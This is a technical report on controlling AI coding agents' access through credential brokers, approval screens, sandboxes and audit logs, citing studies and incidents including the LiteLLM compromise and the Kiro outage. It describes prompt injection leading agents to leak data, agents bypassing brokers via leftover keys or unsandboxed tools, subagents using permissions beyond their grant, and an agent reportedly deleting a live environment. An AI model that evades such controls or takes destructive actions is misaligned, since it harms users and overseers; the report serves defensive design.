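| Wrong repository | Open a pull request in `example/billing` | Refuse | No rule names that repository |
| Production target | Deploy a build to `production/shop` | Refuse without asking the developer | The only deployment rule names staging |
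| Harmless requests that are harmful together | Read the staging logs, then push `agent/fix-417` | Allow the read, refuse the push | Reading the logs removed the permission to push |

Rules that examine one request at a time would allow both the read and the push. But the agent could then publish the customers' addresses by copying log lines into a commit, either because it followed planted instructions or to create realistic test data. The `after_use` rule prevents this. It also removes the permission to open a pull request, because even a short title can hold an email address.

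If the deployment fails, the agent can read the logs to find out why, but the rule then prevents it from pushing a fix. The developer could start a new task and describe the error without including customer data. A better solution is to strip the addresses from the logs before the agent sees them, which makes the rule unnecessary.

### How CB4A makes and approves decisions

In Hartman's CB4A, the decision point never touches credentials. It receives the request, the agent's certified identity, the current policy and a record of the agent's usual behaviour, and returns a signed answer, which may grant less than the agent requested. Separating the decision from the credentials limits what an attacker gains and lets developers test the policy without real credentials.

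CB4A also requires a typed, compiled policy language and forbids building rules by joining pieces of text. Otherwise an agent could put rule syntax in a branch name and change what the policy means.

Each request goes to one of three approval levels:

| Level | Which requests | How approval works |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Low-risk requests that the policy already authorises and that fit the agent's usual behaviour | The decision point approves in under 10 milliseconds |
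| Human | Moderate-risk or unusual requests | A person answers a notification; by default, silence for five minutes means refusal |
| Human with a second factor | High-risk, destructive or administrative requests | A person approves and proves their identity with a security key or similar; codes by text message don't count |

In the running example, the pull request belongs at the automatic level and the staging deployment at the human level. Adding a collaborator would belong at the highest level, but this task's policy doesn't permit it, so the broker should refuse it without asking anyone. Hartman wants a company's requests to go to the owner of the agent or service, because approvers in a general queue won't know what the agent is supposed to be doing.

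The agent attaches a justification to each request, such as "Post weekly standup summary". CB4A forbids the decision point from using this text, because a compromised agent can write whatever is most persuasive. The broker keeps the justification only for later investigations.

At the human level, the notification shows the approver the agent's justification, so the agent's text can still influence the decision. Hartman's claim that no risk remains if implementers follow the draft is therefore true only of automatic decisions. It would be safer to show the parsed request and either omit the justification or label it as unverified.

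### Fixed rules, shrinking permissions or a reasoning engine

Fixed rules are easy to read and test, and nothing the agent reads can change them. They suit tasks where the developer can list what the agent needs, such as one pull request and one deployment. They work less well for a company-wide assistant, because whether it should open a document may depend on who is asking, what that person is working on and what the document contains.

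Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a design from the network company Cloudflare whose fixed rules depend on what the agent has already done. Each task starts with a ceiling, which is the set of actions that its approved template, the person who started it and the agent service all permit, minus any that the data's owners forbid. When the agent accesses protected data, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes permissions that the policy has named in advance. Nothing restores them during that task, not even a person's approval. The `after_use` rule above is a small version of this.

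If the agent sends several requests at once, a push might get through while the broker is still processing the read. In Silverlock's design, the program that runs the agent's tools holds back the protected data until every enforcement point confirms that it has switched to the narrower permissions. If one doesn't answer, the agent never receives the data.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. When it fetches the report, it loses access to the processor and the processor's support desk. If it then tries to follow a note planted in a ledger that says to attach the full account history to a support case, the request fails. The agent can still post a summary to the finance team, but only as a status and some totals, because free text could carry the account history.

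Silverlock acknowledges that a broad ratchet policy will also block harmless work, because the ratchet records that the agent has read the logs but cannot detect whether a push contains log data.

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's approach, which relies more on judgement. Fixed policies form a "floor" that always applies. AI systems work out most of the other facts in advance, such as how sensitive a document is and what each employee is working on, because there isn't time to do so during a request. A fast check uses those facts to allow the request, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking the person to touch a security key or get a manager's approval. Slower analysis looks for patterns across many actions and can cut off access later. Silverlock characterises the approach as putting a reasoning engine behind each authorisation decision, which is fair but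 could suggest that a language model considers every request from scratch.

In one example, an AI sales agent tries to open a confidential strategy document. A fixed policy requires a matching work assignment for such documents, and the user has none. So the user must confirm that they wanted the agent to open the document, then get approval from the team that owns it. AI supplies the facts about the document and the user, but the fixed policy triggers these checks.

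Beyond Zero can detect behavior that a short list of rules would miss, such as an employee opening far more files than their colleagues. It can also ask a person to justify an action and compare the answer with the document's contents, whereas CB4A's decision point must ignore the agent's justification. A person's explanation is better evidence than an agent's, provided the agent can't write it for them. But Beyond Zero also infers intent from the agent's prompts and plans, and Silverlock objects that an attacker can influence both with planted text.

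The two designs differ most in whether judgement can add access. Valente and Zalewski want permissions to grow and shrink with the work, and envisage dropping some checks when the risk looks low. In Silverlock's model, a running task's permissions can only shrink.

Neither paper reports measurements, though Google has promised implementation data in later papers. There is no evidence yet about which design prevents more harm or interrupts more work. Silverlock considers the two designs compatible. A broker could sensibly combine them by letting a model refuse a request or send it to a person, but never allow one that the fixed rules forbid. If planted text fools the model, the agent still can't do anything those rules forbid.

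### Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

In many coding agents, the agent writes the description that the person approves, so a misled agent can describe a harmful command as a routine one. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes that a trusted program outside the agent should write the description from the actual command and display it where the agent cannot alter it. The program also calculates a hash of the approved action. If the agent then tries to run anything else, the hash doesn't match and the program refuses to run it.

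Weng built the parts that describe commands and check hashes, but assumed that the agent could neither go around the program nor tamper with the approval screen. The prototype refused all three commands that were swapped after approval, which confirms only that the comparison works. Two larger tests show how hard it is to describe arbitrary commands:

- On 1,330 examples of ordinary Unix tools used for harmful purposes, the prototype flagged 90.0% and let 10.0% pass without a prompt. Of the 133 it missed, 85 wrote to scratch directories such as `/tmp`, so the figure somewhat overstates the danger.
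- On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, nearly always because the tool wasn't on its list of trusted tools.

A longer list of trusted tools would reduce the prompts but let more abuse through. Weng concludes that a program that only examines commands cannot avoid this trade-off.

A broker with typed requests mostly avoids the problem, because `deploy_build` has one meaning and the broker can describe it completely. The approval for the staging deployment could cover this record:

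```json
{
  "operation": "deploy_build",
  "service": "staging/shop",
  "build_sha256": "b7e4...",
  "preconditions": {"running_build_sha256": "19ac..."},
  "uses": 1,
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T14:15:00Z"
}
```

The broker hashes the whole record when the developer approves it, then hashes it again just before the deployment and compares the two hashes. UT Austin's lecture slides on authorisation describe the same method and warn that "Approve deployment" alone is not enough.

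The record has to identify the build itself. If it named only the branch, the agent could push another commit after the approval, and the broker would deploy code that the developer hadn't reviewed. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent, meaning that an approved call has a different effect because something it refers to has changed.

The precondition covers changes to the service. If a colleague deploys another build after the developer approves the request, the broker should ask again, because the developer agreed to replace a different build. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a payment that someone approves shortly before the company blocks the vendor. The old approval should no longer work. The system in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) also uses up the permission before the action runs, as a lease with a use limit should.

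Even an unchanged command can do something unexpected. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks in test environments built to expose differences between what was approved and what happened. In 9 of 20 runs, an approved git commit command also committed an extra file that a hook in the repository had added. In 18 of 19 runs, a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) used a permission granted only to the main session.

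Wang then tested a token that tied each permission to one agent, session, tool and scope. It blocked every case involving a subagent but only one of the nine unexpected commits, because in the other eight the agent ran exactly the approved command. A hash of the request would have the same limitation. This is another reason to run the tool from a clean directory without the agent's hooks.

Wang's paper is a working draft that covers one coding agent and relies on Wang's own definition of what an approval permits. Some developers may expect an approval to extend to subagents, so a broker's policy should specify whether it does.

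### Approval fatigue

People who see too many prompts may stop reading them. tianpan.co (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured mistakes directly by giving each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asking them to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a report from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both approved, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the report came from.

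| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

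Giving people more information helped, although they also refused slightly more harmless requests. The benefit of reorganising the log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

The study lasted about 20 minutes per person, so it doesn't measure fatigue that builds up over weeks. Harmful requests are also much rarer in ordinary work than the study's one in two, which may make people less alert. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. A broker should therefore use human approval as a last check, after its rules have refused everything they can.

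Careful review of 60 prompts a day, at 33 seconds each, would also take a developer 33 minutes. The policy above needs only one approval per task, for the deployment. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and the sandboxed version of Claude Code reduce prompts by asking only when an operation crosses the sandbox boundary. Silverlock requires approval only for changes to a task's template and for high-risk actions that the ceiling already permits.

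Hartman proposes limiting how often an agent can ask for approval and requiring a pause after several approvals in a row. He also suggests occasionally presenting a harmless request as suspicious, to check that approvers are paying attention. This could backfire if people learn from these tests that warnings are usually false.

### Permissions combined across agents

Two agents can cause harm together even if each follows its own policy. Suppose task 17 may read the staging logs but not push, while task 18 updates public documentation and may push but not read logs. If they share a folder, task 17 can save log lines there and task 18 can publish them. An `after_use` rule in either policy would not prevent this, because neither task performs both operations.

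Hartman proposes looking for suspicious combinations of requests across agents. This check is part of the most advanced version of CB4A, and a simpler system without it would approve both requests. The check works poorly until the system has learned what normal behaviour looks like.

In Silverlock, all work within a task shares the same permissions, including work by subagents, so starting a subagent cannot restore permissions that the ratchet removed. If protected data passes to a new task, that task starts with restricted permissions too. This works only if the broker has a record of the transfer, so separate tasks shouldn't share a folder that both can write to.

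Another approach is to track where data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which sources went into each file and checks those sources before the file is sent out. They tested it as an automatic gate with two small models, using 120 attack runs and 120 harmless runs per model. In the attack runs, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. In the harmless runs, completed tasks fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106.

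Tracking sources can be more precise than a ratchet, because the agent can still send out files unrelated to the protected data. But a model can repeat anything in its conversation. If the monitor counts the whole conversation as a source, every file the agent writes after reading the logs inherits their restrictions, much as with a ratchet. The monitor also needs a complete record of what the tools did. It caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when it had the complete record, but 64% when some of it was missing.

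Limits on use can also add up across agents. If ten tasks may each deploy to staging once, the service can receive ten deployments in a row, so the broker should also count deployments per service.

Deciding what to allow is harder when an agent works for several people. Suppose it answers questions for Alice, who is allowed to see revenue figures, and Bob, who isn't. It could use only information that both are allowed to see, but that would make it less useful to Alice. Silverlock considers this problem unsolved, because today's standards don't keep permissions attached to each piece of information as the model reads and rewrites it.

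### What the audit record must contain

After an incident, the developer needs to know what the agent did, who it was working for, which rule allowed it and what changed. GitHub's own records may not show this if the broker uses the developer's token. The broker's record of the deployment could look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:03:12Z",
  "task": "task-17",
  "agent_session": "agent-session-17",
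  "on_behalf_of": "developer",
  "operation": "deploy_build",
  "type": "update",
  "service": "staging/shop",
  "policy_version": 3,
  "decision": "allowed",
  "approved_by": "developer",
  "approved_request_sha256": "5d20...",
  "executed_request_sha256": "5d20...",
  "lease_id": "lease-17-2",
  "build_before": "19ac...",
  "build_after": "b7e4...",
  "result": "succeeded",
  "previous_entry_sha256": "e81f..."
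}
```

The matching request hashes show that the broker carried out what the developer approved. The policy version matters because the rules may have changed since. Silverlock recommends recording whether each action read, created, updated or deleted data, and how much data it affected, because reading ten thousand records is a very different problem from changing them.

CB4A's sample log entry includes the agent, the decision, the approval level and the approver, but it has no field for the result or the policy version. It stores a hash of the full request, which can confirm that a saved copy is genuine but can't recreate a lost one, so the broker needs to keep the request as well. If the broker gives the agent a minted token, it also has to compare its records with the service's logs, because it doesn't see what the agent does with the token.

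The record should also include refused requests. Several refused attempts to deploy to production may mean that planted text has misled the agent, or that the policy lacks a permission the task needs. Silverlock would use such evidence to propose policy changes for future tasks, but a person would have to approve them, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine.

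The broker should write these entries from what it observes rather than from the agent's own account. It should leave out credentials, and it rarely needs to store whole prompts or responses, which may contain personal information. Cloudflare's *Give agents write access. Keep control* describes a product that also labels each change inside the application where the agent made it, so colleagues can recognise an agent's work without opening the log.

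An attacker who controls the broker may try to erase the evidence, so Hartman keeps the log in a separate system where the broker can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, but regularly copying the latest hash to another system would expose the change.

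## Bypass, broker compromise and harmful use of permitted commands

The policy, its approvals and the audit record cover only requests that reach the broker. An agent that finds an old AWS key and calls AWS directly avoids all three.

### How agents get around a broker

A bypass requires a credential that the service accepts and a route to the service that avoids the broker. In principle, removing either one prevents it. But people often restore one by accident, such as by logging in to `gh` again or approving a new domain, so removing both is safer.

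Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a wrapper that removes inherited environment variables such as `GH_TOKEN` before it starts Claude Code. On a cloud machine, the sandbox also has to block the metadata service. Neither measure protects a secret saved in the project folder, because the agent has to read that folder to do its job.

A sandbox may cover less of the agent than the developer expects. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover hooks, local tool servers, monitors that plug-ins start, or the agent's own tools for reading and editing files. Only permission rules limit the file tools, so if a developer hides `~/.aws` from sandboxed commands but adds no rule for the file-reading tool, the agent may still be able to open the credentials file.

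Developers can fix this by running the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta tool that applies the same limits to everything in the session. They should also prevent the agent from writing to its own configuration files, because a hook saved there could run outside the sandbox in the next session.

Some setups deliberately exempt a command from the sandbox. Apache Magpie runs `gh` outside the sandbox so that `gh` can read its token while sandboxed commands cannot. The sandbox's network filter therefore doesn't apply to `gh`, and Magpie relies on the developer to confirm each command that changes something. A developer who adds a broker for GitHub should remove this exception, or the agent can still bypass the broker by running `gh` outside the sandbox.

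If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without it, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. This can happen on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, where the default security policy blocks bubblewrap, the program that builds the sandbox, until an administrator allows it. With `failIfUnavailable` turned on, Claude Code stops with an error instead. Another setting, `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, controls whether Claude can ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. Anyone who relies on a broker should turn on `failIfUnavailable` and turn off `allowUnsandboxedCommands`.

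Claude Code's built-in network proxy approves connections by the host name that the client supplies, and it doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to use an approved domain to reach a host that isn't on the allowlist. The remedy is a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, as the proxies for credential injection do.

### Three lessons from cloud access brokers

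Companies met the bypass problem earlier with cloud access security brokers (CASBs), products that sit between employees and cloud services and enforce company rules. Hartman takes three lessons from them for CB4A:

1. Keep credentials where agents can't reach them. The agent should have no network connection to the vault, no permission to read its secrets and no access to files that contain credentials.
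2. Enforce the route in the network. A compromised agent can ignore a setting that asks it to use the broker, so a firewall or similar control has to block direct connections to the service.
3. Look for bypasses that succeed anyway. The operator should compare the service's own log with the broker's and investigate any call that appears only in the service's log.

For the second lesson, Hartman also suggests making name lookups return the broker's address instead of the service's. This is weak on its own because a program that already knows the service's address can skip the lookup.

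Comparing logs works best when the agent has its own identity. If the broker uses a GitHub App, every action under the app's name should match an entry in the broker's log. But if the agent finds and uses a forgotten copy of the developer's ordinary token, its actions are hard to separate from the developer's own, so the comparison is less likely to catch the misuse.

Canary credentials can help with forgotten credentials. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a canary, so any attempt to use it triggers an alert. Hartman puts canaries in the credential store and recommends similar traps at the services. An operator could also leave a canary with no real permissions where developers tend to forget old keys.

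### Checks that an operator can run

The operator should run these checks from inside an agent session, because a separate terminal may have different settings. The checks require a test repository and a marker file containing a fake credential.

| Check | Expected result | What another result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Open a pull request in the test repository through the broker | It succeeds and appears in the broker's log and GitHub's | The broker or its policy is broken |
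| Request a pull request in a repository outside the grant | The broker refuses and logs the request | The policy is too broad |
| Read the marker file with a shell command | The command fails | The sandbox does not hide that directory |
| Read the marker file with the agent's file tool, a hook and a local tool server | All three fail | Part of the agent runs outside the sandbox |
| List the names of environment variables | No real credentials, only placeholders | The agent inherited the developer's variables |
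| Connect to GitHub without using the broker | No connection | The network allows a direct route |
| Contact the metadata service | No response | The agent can obtain the machine's credentials |
| Stop the broker and repeat the first check | The request fails | The tool has another credential and route |
| On a spare machine, remove a program that the sandbox needs, then start the agent | The agent runs no commands | The agent continues without its sandbox |

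The first check is needed to interpret the others, because an agent with no working network would pass most of the negative checks. Similarly, Kenney and colleagues' broken FRED connector leaked no key.

According to Apache Magpie, a file hidden by the sandbox on Linux produces the same error as a missing file, so the operator should also confirm from outside the sandbox that the marker file exists. On a Mac, the error for a hidden file usually says that the operation is not permitted.

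The operator should repeat the checks after updating the agent, the sandbox or the operating system. Anthropic warns that its sandbox runtime can start normally without loading the developer's settings. The checks find configuration mistakes, but even if they pass, a skilled attacker might find another route.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Even if no agent can bypass the broker, an attacker may target the broker itself. LiteLLM, the AI gateway that Hartman cites, is a similar target because it passes requests to several AI providers and often holds the API keys for them.

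On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent what they found to a domain that doesn't belong to the project. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that the second version ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

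The attack began with Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's developers used to scan their software for vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the security company Forcepoint, reports that a malicious copy of Trivy searched the memory of LiteLLM's build machine and stole the token for publishing to PyPI. LiteLLM also believes the compromise came through Trivy, but was still investigating when it published its statement.

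Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and reports how long each stage took. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads, while InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives over 40,000. Neither download figure measures the number of victims, since an automated build may download the same package many times.

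Hartman writes that the attackers took an estimated 300 GB or more of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. He gives no source for these figures, and neither appears in the article or the LiteLLM statement he cites for the incident. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) also gives 500,000, but as the number of stolen credentials. The two claims are very different because one company can have thousands of credentials.

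The security company Hudson Rock obtained some of the stolen data and describes it in InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026). The archive was 153 GB and contained 433,909 files. Hudson Rock traced 118,829 of the captured build environments to 2,488 company domains, but many other files contained nothing that identified their owner. The company sells access to this data, so it benefits if the breach looks large, but even its figures don't support Hartman's estimate of 500,000 corporate identities. That estimate may cover the wider campaign, which also hit Trivy and other software.

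Hartman presents the attack as an example of the danger of one process holding too many long-lived credentials. That description fits LiteLLM's purpose better than it fits the attack, because the malware took whatever it found on any machine that installed the package. LiteLLM says its official gateway image was not affected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. The data that Hudson Rock could trace came from build systems. The attack is strong evidence against leaving long-lived credentials on ordinary machines, a problem that brokers reduce. It also shows a risk of using brokers, since a broker could have installed the same package.

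### Reducing what a compromised broker exposes

PyPI recommends locking each dependency to an exact version and hash, and waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM, since PyPI quarantined them within hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception to this wait. PyPI also recommends short-lived publishing tokens instead of stored ones, and LiteLLM has since adopted them.

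CB4A splits the broker into a decision point and a delivery point, which keeps malware in the decision point away from the credentials. But if both parts install the same malicious package, the attacker can compromise both. The two parts should therefore run under separate accounts, or preferably on separate machines, and the delivery point should have as few dependencies as possible.

Erasing a strong credential from memory immediately after use works well against malware that copies the memory once, but malware that stays in the process can capture the credential at the next request. A hardware security module gives stronger protection because it signs data without releasing its key. If the module holds the GitHub App's private key, an attacker can request signatures while controlling the broker but can't copy the key.

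In the Trivy theft, the scanner could read the publishing token because both were on the same machine at the same time. As a simpler precaution, developers should scan a broker's code in a job that has no credentials. They should also avoid installing monitoring or diagnostic tools alongside the running broker unless they trust those tools with everything the broker holds.

Separate brokers limit the damage further. The developer could use one broker for GitHub and another for the staging service, with different accounts and vault access, and give neither access to production. An attacker who takes over the staging broker could then damage staging but not the repositories. However, the developer has more software to update. Two copies of the same broker also have the same flaws, so one malicious dependency could still compromise both.

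After a broker compromise, the operator has to replace every credential the broker could reach, because the attacker may have copied some without using them yet. Datadog Security Labs similarly advises treating any machine that installed the malicious LiteLLM versions as fully exposed. Replacing the credentials is much easier if the operator already keeps a list of what each broker can reach.

### When the broker stops working

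Even without an attack, a broker can crash, and every agent that depends on it may then have to stop. CB4A generally fails closed, meaning it refuses requests when a component isn't working. The table shows how CB4A's rules apply to the running example, where the broker can approve the pull request automatically but the deployment needs the developer's approval.

| What fails | CB4A's response | Effect on the running example |
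|---|---|---|
| Decision point, delivery point or vault | Issues no credentials | The agent can't get access for either operation |
| Audit log | Issues no credentials, because nobody could trace their use | The agent can't get access for either operation |
| Approval service | Continues with automatic approvals only | The agent can open the pull request but not deploy |
| Identity service | Starts no new sessions but accepts existing identities until they expire | An agent that is already running can continue |

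Failing closed doesn't withdraw tokens that the broker has already issued, and the broker can't revoke them until it restarts.

Refusing requests also creates pressure to bypass the broker. If the broker fails during an important release, someone might paste a personal token into the sandbox so the agent can finish, and the token could still be there a month later.

Hartman's remedy is an emergency procedure called break-glass access. Two people must authorise it, it expires after 30 minutes by default, and the organisation must review each use afterwards. Emergency requests skip the decision point, but the audit log still records them.

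This procedure can't work while the audit log is down, and it presumably still needs the delivery point and the vault. It also belongs to the second of CB4A's three feature levels, although even the smallest version has to fail closed. A small team could therefore have strict refusals and no approved way around them, which makes improvised exceptions more likely. A developer who works alone also has no second person to ask.

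For the staging deployment, giving emergency access to the developer is simpler than giving it to the agent. The developer keeps a separate login, protected by a hardware key and unavailable to the sandbox. When the broker is down, the developer uses this login to deploy by hand, so the release can go ahead while the agent waits for the broker. The team should practise this before an emergency.

### The Kiro outage

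A broker that works as designed can still carry out a harmful request if its policy allows it. An AWS outage in December 2025 shows how an agent can cause this kind of harm, although nobody has reported that a broker was involved. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending.

The *Financial Times* blamed the outage on Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter and said the outage lasted 13 hours. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the central claim, that Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had operator-level permissions and that AWS did not yet require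 peer review.

Amazon rejects this account and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the cause was a misconfigured role and that the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports an AWS spokesperson's statement that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action.

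The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon may therefore be denying only that the incident affected AWS, not that it happened.

Accounts of the December outage disagree more about blame than about events. Amazon's reply does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment, and AWS has not published its internal report, so outsiders can't check the details. The role's permissions and the agent's decision could both have been causes. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake, but this doesn't mean a person was equally likely to make it.

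Hiding the credential from Kiro would not have helped under either account, because the role itself permitted the change that caused the outage.

### Controls that would have mattered

Docker recommends giving an agent its own identity, with only the permissions the task needs. If Kiro only had to investigate a problem, a read-only role would have been enough, and AWS would have refused the deletion. A separate identity with the engineer's full permissions would have made the logs clearer but would not have prevented the outage.

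Docker also argues that its proxy could block a deletion by leaving the relevant AWS address off the list of allowed hosts. This works for an agent that only reads cost data, but not for the staging deployment, because a list of hosts can't distinguish updates from deletions. The role's permissions or a typed request has to make that distinction.

Peer review might have prevented the outage if the reviewer had seen that the change would delete a live environment, though reviewers sometimes approve harmful requests.

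Some controls make a mistake easier to undo. For the staging deployment, the broker could start the new build alongside the old one, send traffic to the new build and keep the old one for a day. If the new build fails, the broker can switch back within moments. For deletions, the broker could disable the resource first and delete it a week later. The agent must not have permission to shorten that wait or remove the old build.

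Keeping old resources costs money, and some actions can't be undone. If the agent publishes customers' email addresses, deleting the page does not remove the copies other people have made. The broker should refuse such actions or require approval.

Backups protect data, but they don't necessarily prevent a long outage. The reports on Cost Explorer describe an interruption of many hours and mention no lost data. A team should therefore check that its backups exist, practise restoring its services and measure how long that takes. The backups need to be in an account that neither the agent nor the broker can change. Otherwise, one overly broad role could allow both the service and its backups to be deleted.

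Volume limits have to count what each request affects as well as the number of requests. Suppose an agent may delete old test records from the staging database, up to 100 at a time. The broker can run each deletion as a database transaction, count the affected records, and cancel the transaction before it becomes permanent if there are more than 100. The broker also needs a limit for the whole task, because 1,000 permitted requests could still delete 100,000 records.

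What the broker counts matters just as much. A limit of one environment per request would have allowed the deletion the *Financial Times* describes, because Kiro reportedly deleted only one. A broker could instead count the running services and databases inside the environment, or refuse to delete anything still receiving traffic.
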